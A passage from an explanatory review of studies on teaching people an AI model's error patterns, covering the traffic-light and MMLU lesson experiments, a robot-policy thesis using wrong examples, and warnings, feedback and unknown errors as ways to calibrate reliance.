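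Participants practised on an example from each group, received feedback, and then read the group's description and learned how accurate people and the AI were on such cases. They later repeated the lessons they had got wrong. One task was to look for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from a real detection program. The other was to answer exam questions from the MMLU collection with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Each condition had about 50 people. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

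| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Practice with feedback only | 80.4 | not tested |
| Full lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Advice on each case, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Full lessons and advice on each case | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The full lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but had no effect on the exam questions. Advising people on each case whether to use the AI did not significantly raise accuracy on either task, and may have lowered it on the exam questions.

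In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) considered three explanations for why the lessons about the language model had failed. There might have been no patterns to teach, the program might have described the patterns badly, or the test might have measured the wrong thing.

To check for patterns, the researchers grouped questions by existing labels, such as school subjects, and calculated two figures for each group. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors, and a group contains 20 of them and 40 right answers, its coverage is 20% and its error ratio is 0.5. The researchers considered a group worth teaching only if its error ratio was at least 0.5, so the model could still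 be right on two-thirds of the questions in such a group.

The errors did form patterns. In the health questions from MMLU, two subjects passed the threshold for GPT-3.5 and contained 36.7% of its errors. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, containing 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, containing 11.2%. Better models leave fewer broad patterns to teach, and their remaining errors may be too scattered for anyone to remember. The lessons also become outdated when the model changes.

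The researchers tested whether programs could identify these known groups from the model's mistakes. Another language model rated the resulting descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The 2023 method's average rating never exceeded 3.25 for any model and set of questions. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often came close to 4, and reached 4.47 on the MMLU mathematics questions. Poor descriptions could therefore explain the earlier failure.

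In the last step, Stringham and colleagues scored people's decisions about when to use the AI, rather than their final answers. They asked 20 people whether they would use it for each of 20 exam questions, before and after a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at anticipating whether the AI would succeed or fail, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009).

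This result is promising but fragile. The study had no group without a lesson, and participants answered the same questions twice, so some of the gain could come from reconsidering them. Participants were mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because crowdworkers in a pilot had often misunderstood the task or not tried. The effect also varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't match them.

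The lesson used the same descriptions as the 2023 study, which is evidence that poor descriptions alone did not cause that study's failure. If the descriptions were good enough to improve people's expectations of the AI, the change in what was measured matters more. A person can know that the AI is weak at a subject and still have no better answer of their own.

People working alone got 52.8% of the exam questions right. If that figure held in a subject where GPT-3.5 was right two times out of three, someone who heeded a warning not to use it would get about 53 of 100 questions right instead of 67. A high error rate is therefore a poor reason to tell people to ignore a model. It matters more whether they would do better without it, and both studies by Mozannar used that comparison to decide what to teach.

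### Teaching a robot's behaviour through wrong examples

Examples can also contain errors that the machine did not make. In mathematics classes, students sometimes learn more in the long run by correcting a wrong solution than by only solving problems. In a student thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested whether the same is true of people learning a robot's policy, the rules that determine what it does in each situation.

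Participants learned to predict the routes of two simulated robots on small grids. One robot delivered a package and had to weigh a longer route against the penalty for crossing mud. The other could pick up a skateboard, which reduced the penalty for each step. The screen showed abstract shapes instead of mud or skateboards, so people had to work out the penalties from demonstrations.

The program selected demonstrations in a way that resembled Bayesian teaching. It simulated a learner with many guesses about the costs, gave less weight to guesses that a demonstration contradicted, and used the learner's updated beliefs to decide what to show next. Every participant saw the same series of demonstrations, and only the practice questions differed. The comparison group of 14 predicted the robot's route. A group of 13 also explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained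 the mistake and then gave the right one. All three groups received feedback on wrong answers. The wrong routes came from common mistakes by participants in earlier research, so they represented people's misconceptions about the robot, not the robot's own failures.

The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions, either immediately (p = 0.53) or 24 to 36 hours later (p = 0.87), and the data supported none of the six hypotheses. The thesis nevertheless claims in its abstract that wrong examples and explanations improve retention. Average scores did rise slightly in those two groups and fall in the comparison group, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.59), and only 30 people took the later test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group. The study is too small to show that wrong examples are useless, but it gives little reason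 to prefer them.

### Simpler safeguards and their costs

A designer could also keep the existing teaching sets and add safeguards, such as showing the true label beside the model's so that people can see which examples are errors. The X-ray experiment did this but had no group without the true labels, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. There is stronger evidence that people need some protection when they see only a model's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The main drawback of showing true labels is that someone has to establish them for every example. They are unlikely to cause much needless distrust, because they confirm the model's correct labels as well as exposing its errors.

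*Mixing right and wrong cases* lets people look for what separates them. In the 2022 study, more people found the right rule with contrasting examples of this kind than with LIME, though the list of typical words may explain the difference. But people may take the mixture as a representative sample of the model's work. Half of the examples in every X-ray teaching set were errors. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, such a set would suggest five times the actual error rate. If people responded by rejecting 100 of its labels at random, about 90 of the rejected labels would be correct.

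People may not be much better than chance at choosing when to override an AI system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the system was right in 75% of trials, and people who overrode its advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. At that accuracy, overriding at random in a task with two possible answers would introduce three errors for every one corrected.

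*Giving feedback* has some support from the traffic-light task, where practice with feedback raised accuracy from 77.2% to 80.4%, though the gain was not statistically significant. The full lessons were 2.2 points better than practice with feedback, but with standard errors of about 1.3 points in each group, this difference could easily be chance. The two groups also practised on examples chosen by different programs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for Mozannar and colleagues' inference that the further gain from the full lessons was not just due to familiarity with the task. Feedback takes time and requires true labels, but here it did not make people more distrustful, as they chose the AI's answer in 24% of cases, compared with 17% without any lesson. More feedback is not always enough, though. In the baseball experiment, people still expected errors on the wrong photographs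 after 40 trials with feedback.

*Stating the model's error rate* takes the least effort of these measures. People cannot work out which labels to doubt from a single overall figure, so it is more likely to change how suspicious they are in general than how well they spot errors. The traffic-light study does not show whether stating the rate helps, because every participant read a card with the AI's average accuracy.

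A warning about particular kinds of case is more useful in principle. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with the AI and warnings. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases but only 40% or 20% of cases in two weak groups. The warnings appeared only on cases from those groups and gave the AI's accuracy on them.

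The warnings clearly helped with one of the six weak groups, which consisted of two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warnings removed that harm. Participants could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew not to trust the AI. With fake reviews, knowing that the AI was probably wrong did not make people more accurate, perhaps because they could not judge the reviews themselves. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with warnings than with the AI alone in any of the three tasks.

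There was also no sign that the warnings caused needless distrust. Participants who saw them did not rate the AI as less trustworthy, and Cabrera and colleagues report that they relied on it more in cases without a warning. With only about 25 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Still, warning people about a few recognisable cases is probably safer than giving a general warning that the model makes mistakes.

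### Errors that nobody has found

To choose examples of a model's failures, the teacher has to know which of the model's labels are wrong. The 2022 method uses each example's true label to calculate the right lesson for it, and the later methods search for patterns among known mistakes. Stringham and colleagues point out that if the labelled data contain no example of a kind of failure, no program can discover it and no one can teach it. The data also have to be new to the model, because a model usually makes fewer errors on its training examples than it will in use.

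The lessons can still extend beyond the exact cases in the data. If a classifier has mistaken several barns with weathervanes for flagpoles, a person can learn to doubt its label for the next such barn, even though no one has checked that photograph. But if no one has tested the classifier on lighthouses, the person can't learn in this way that it also fails on them.

The 2022 experiment offers a small test of this limit, because the nine teaching examples left out two of the 11 topics. People who deferred scored 51.4 on questions about the nine topics they had practised and 43.0 on questions about the other two. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few questions about the missing topics to rule out chance.

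A list of known failures could make unknown ones more dangerous if people assume that the list is complete. In the study of warnings, people relied more on the AI when they saw no warning, which was sensible because it was right in 95% of those cases. This would have been harmful if the researchers had missed a group of cases that the AI often got wrong. Among the 20 people who learned about GPT-3.5's failures, accuracy in anticipating the AI's performance on questions that matched none of the taught patterns rose from 0% to 63%, presumably because they too became more willing to use it.

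People who learn from examples also depend on the teacher's honesty. Mozannar and colleagues warned in 2022 that a teacher who fabricated the AI's answers during the lesson could teach people to rely on it in any way the teacher wanted. Accidentally mislabeled examples would do similar harm on a smaller scale, because people would learn to doubt a model where it was right.

The original form of Bayesian teaching does not have this limitation, because it needs the model's label for a photograph but not the true one. A program can therefore choose examples for an image that no one has checked. In principle, an expert could discover an unknown error by inferring from the examples that the classifier has labeled the image a flagpole when it plainly shows a barn. But the examples would first have to convey the wrong label, and in the ImageNet experiment carefully selected examples did this hardly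 better than random ones.
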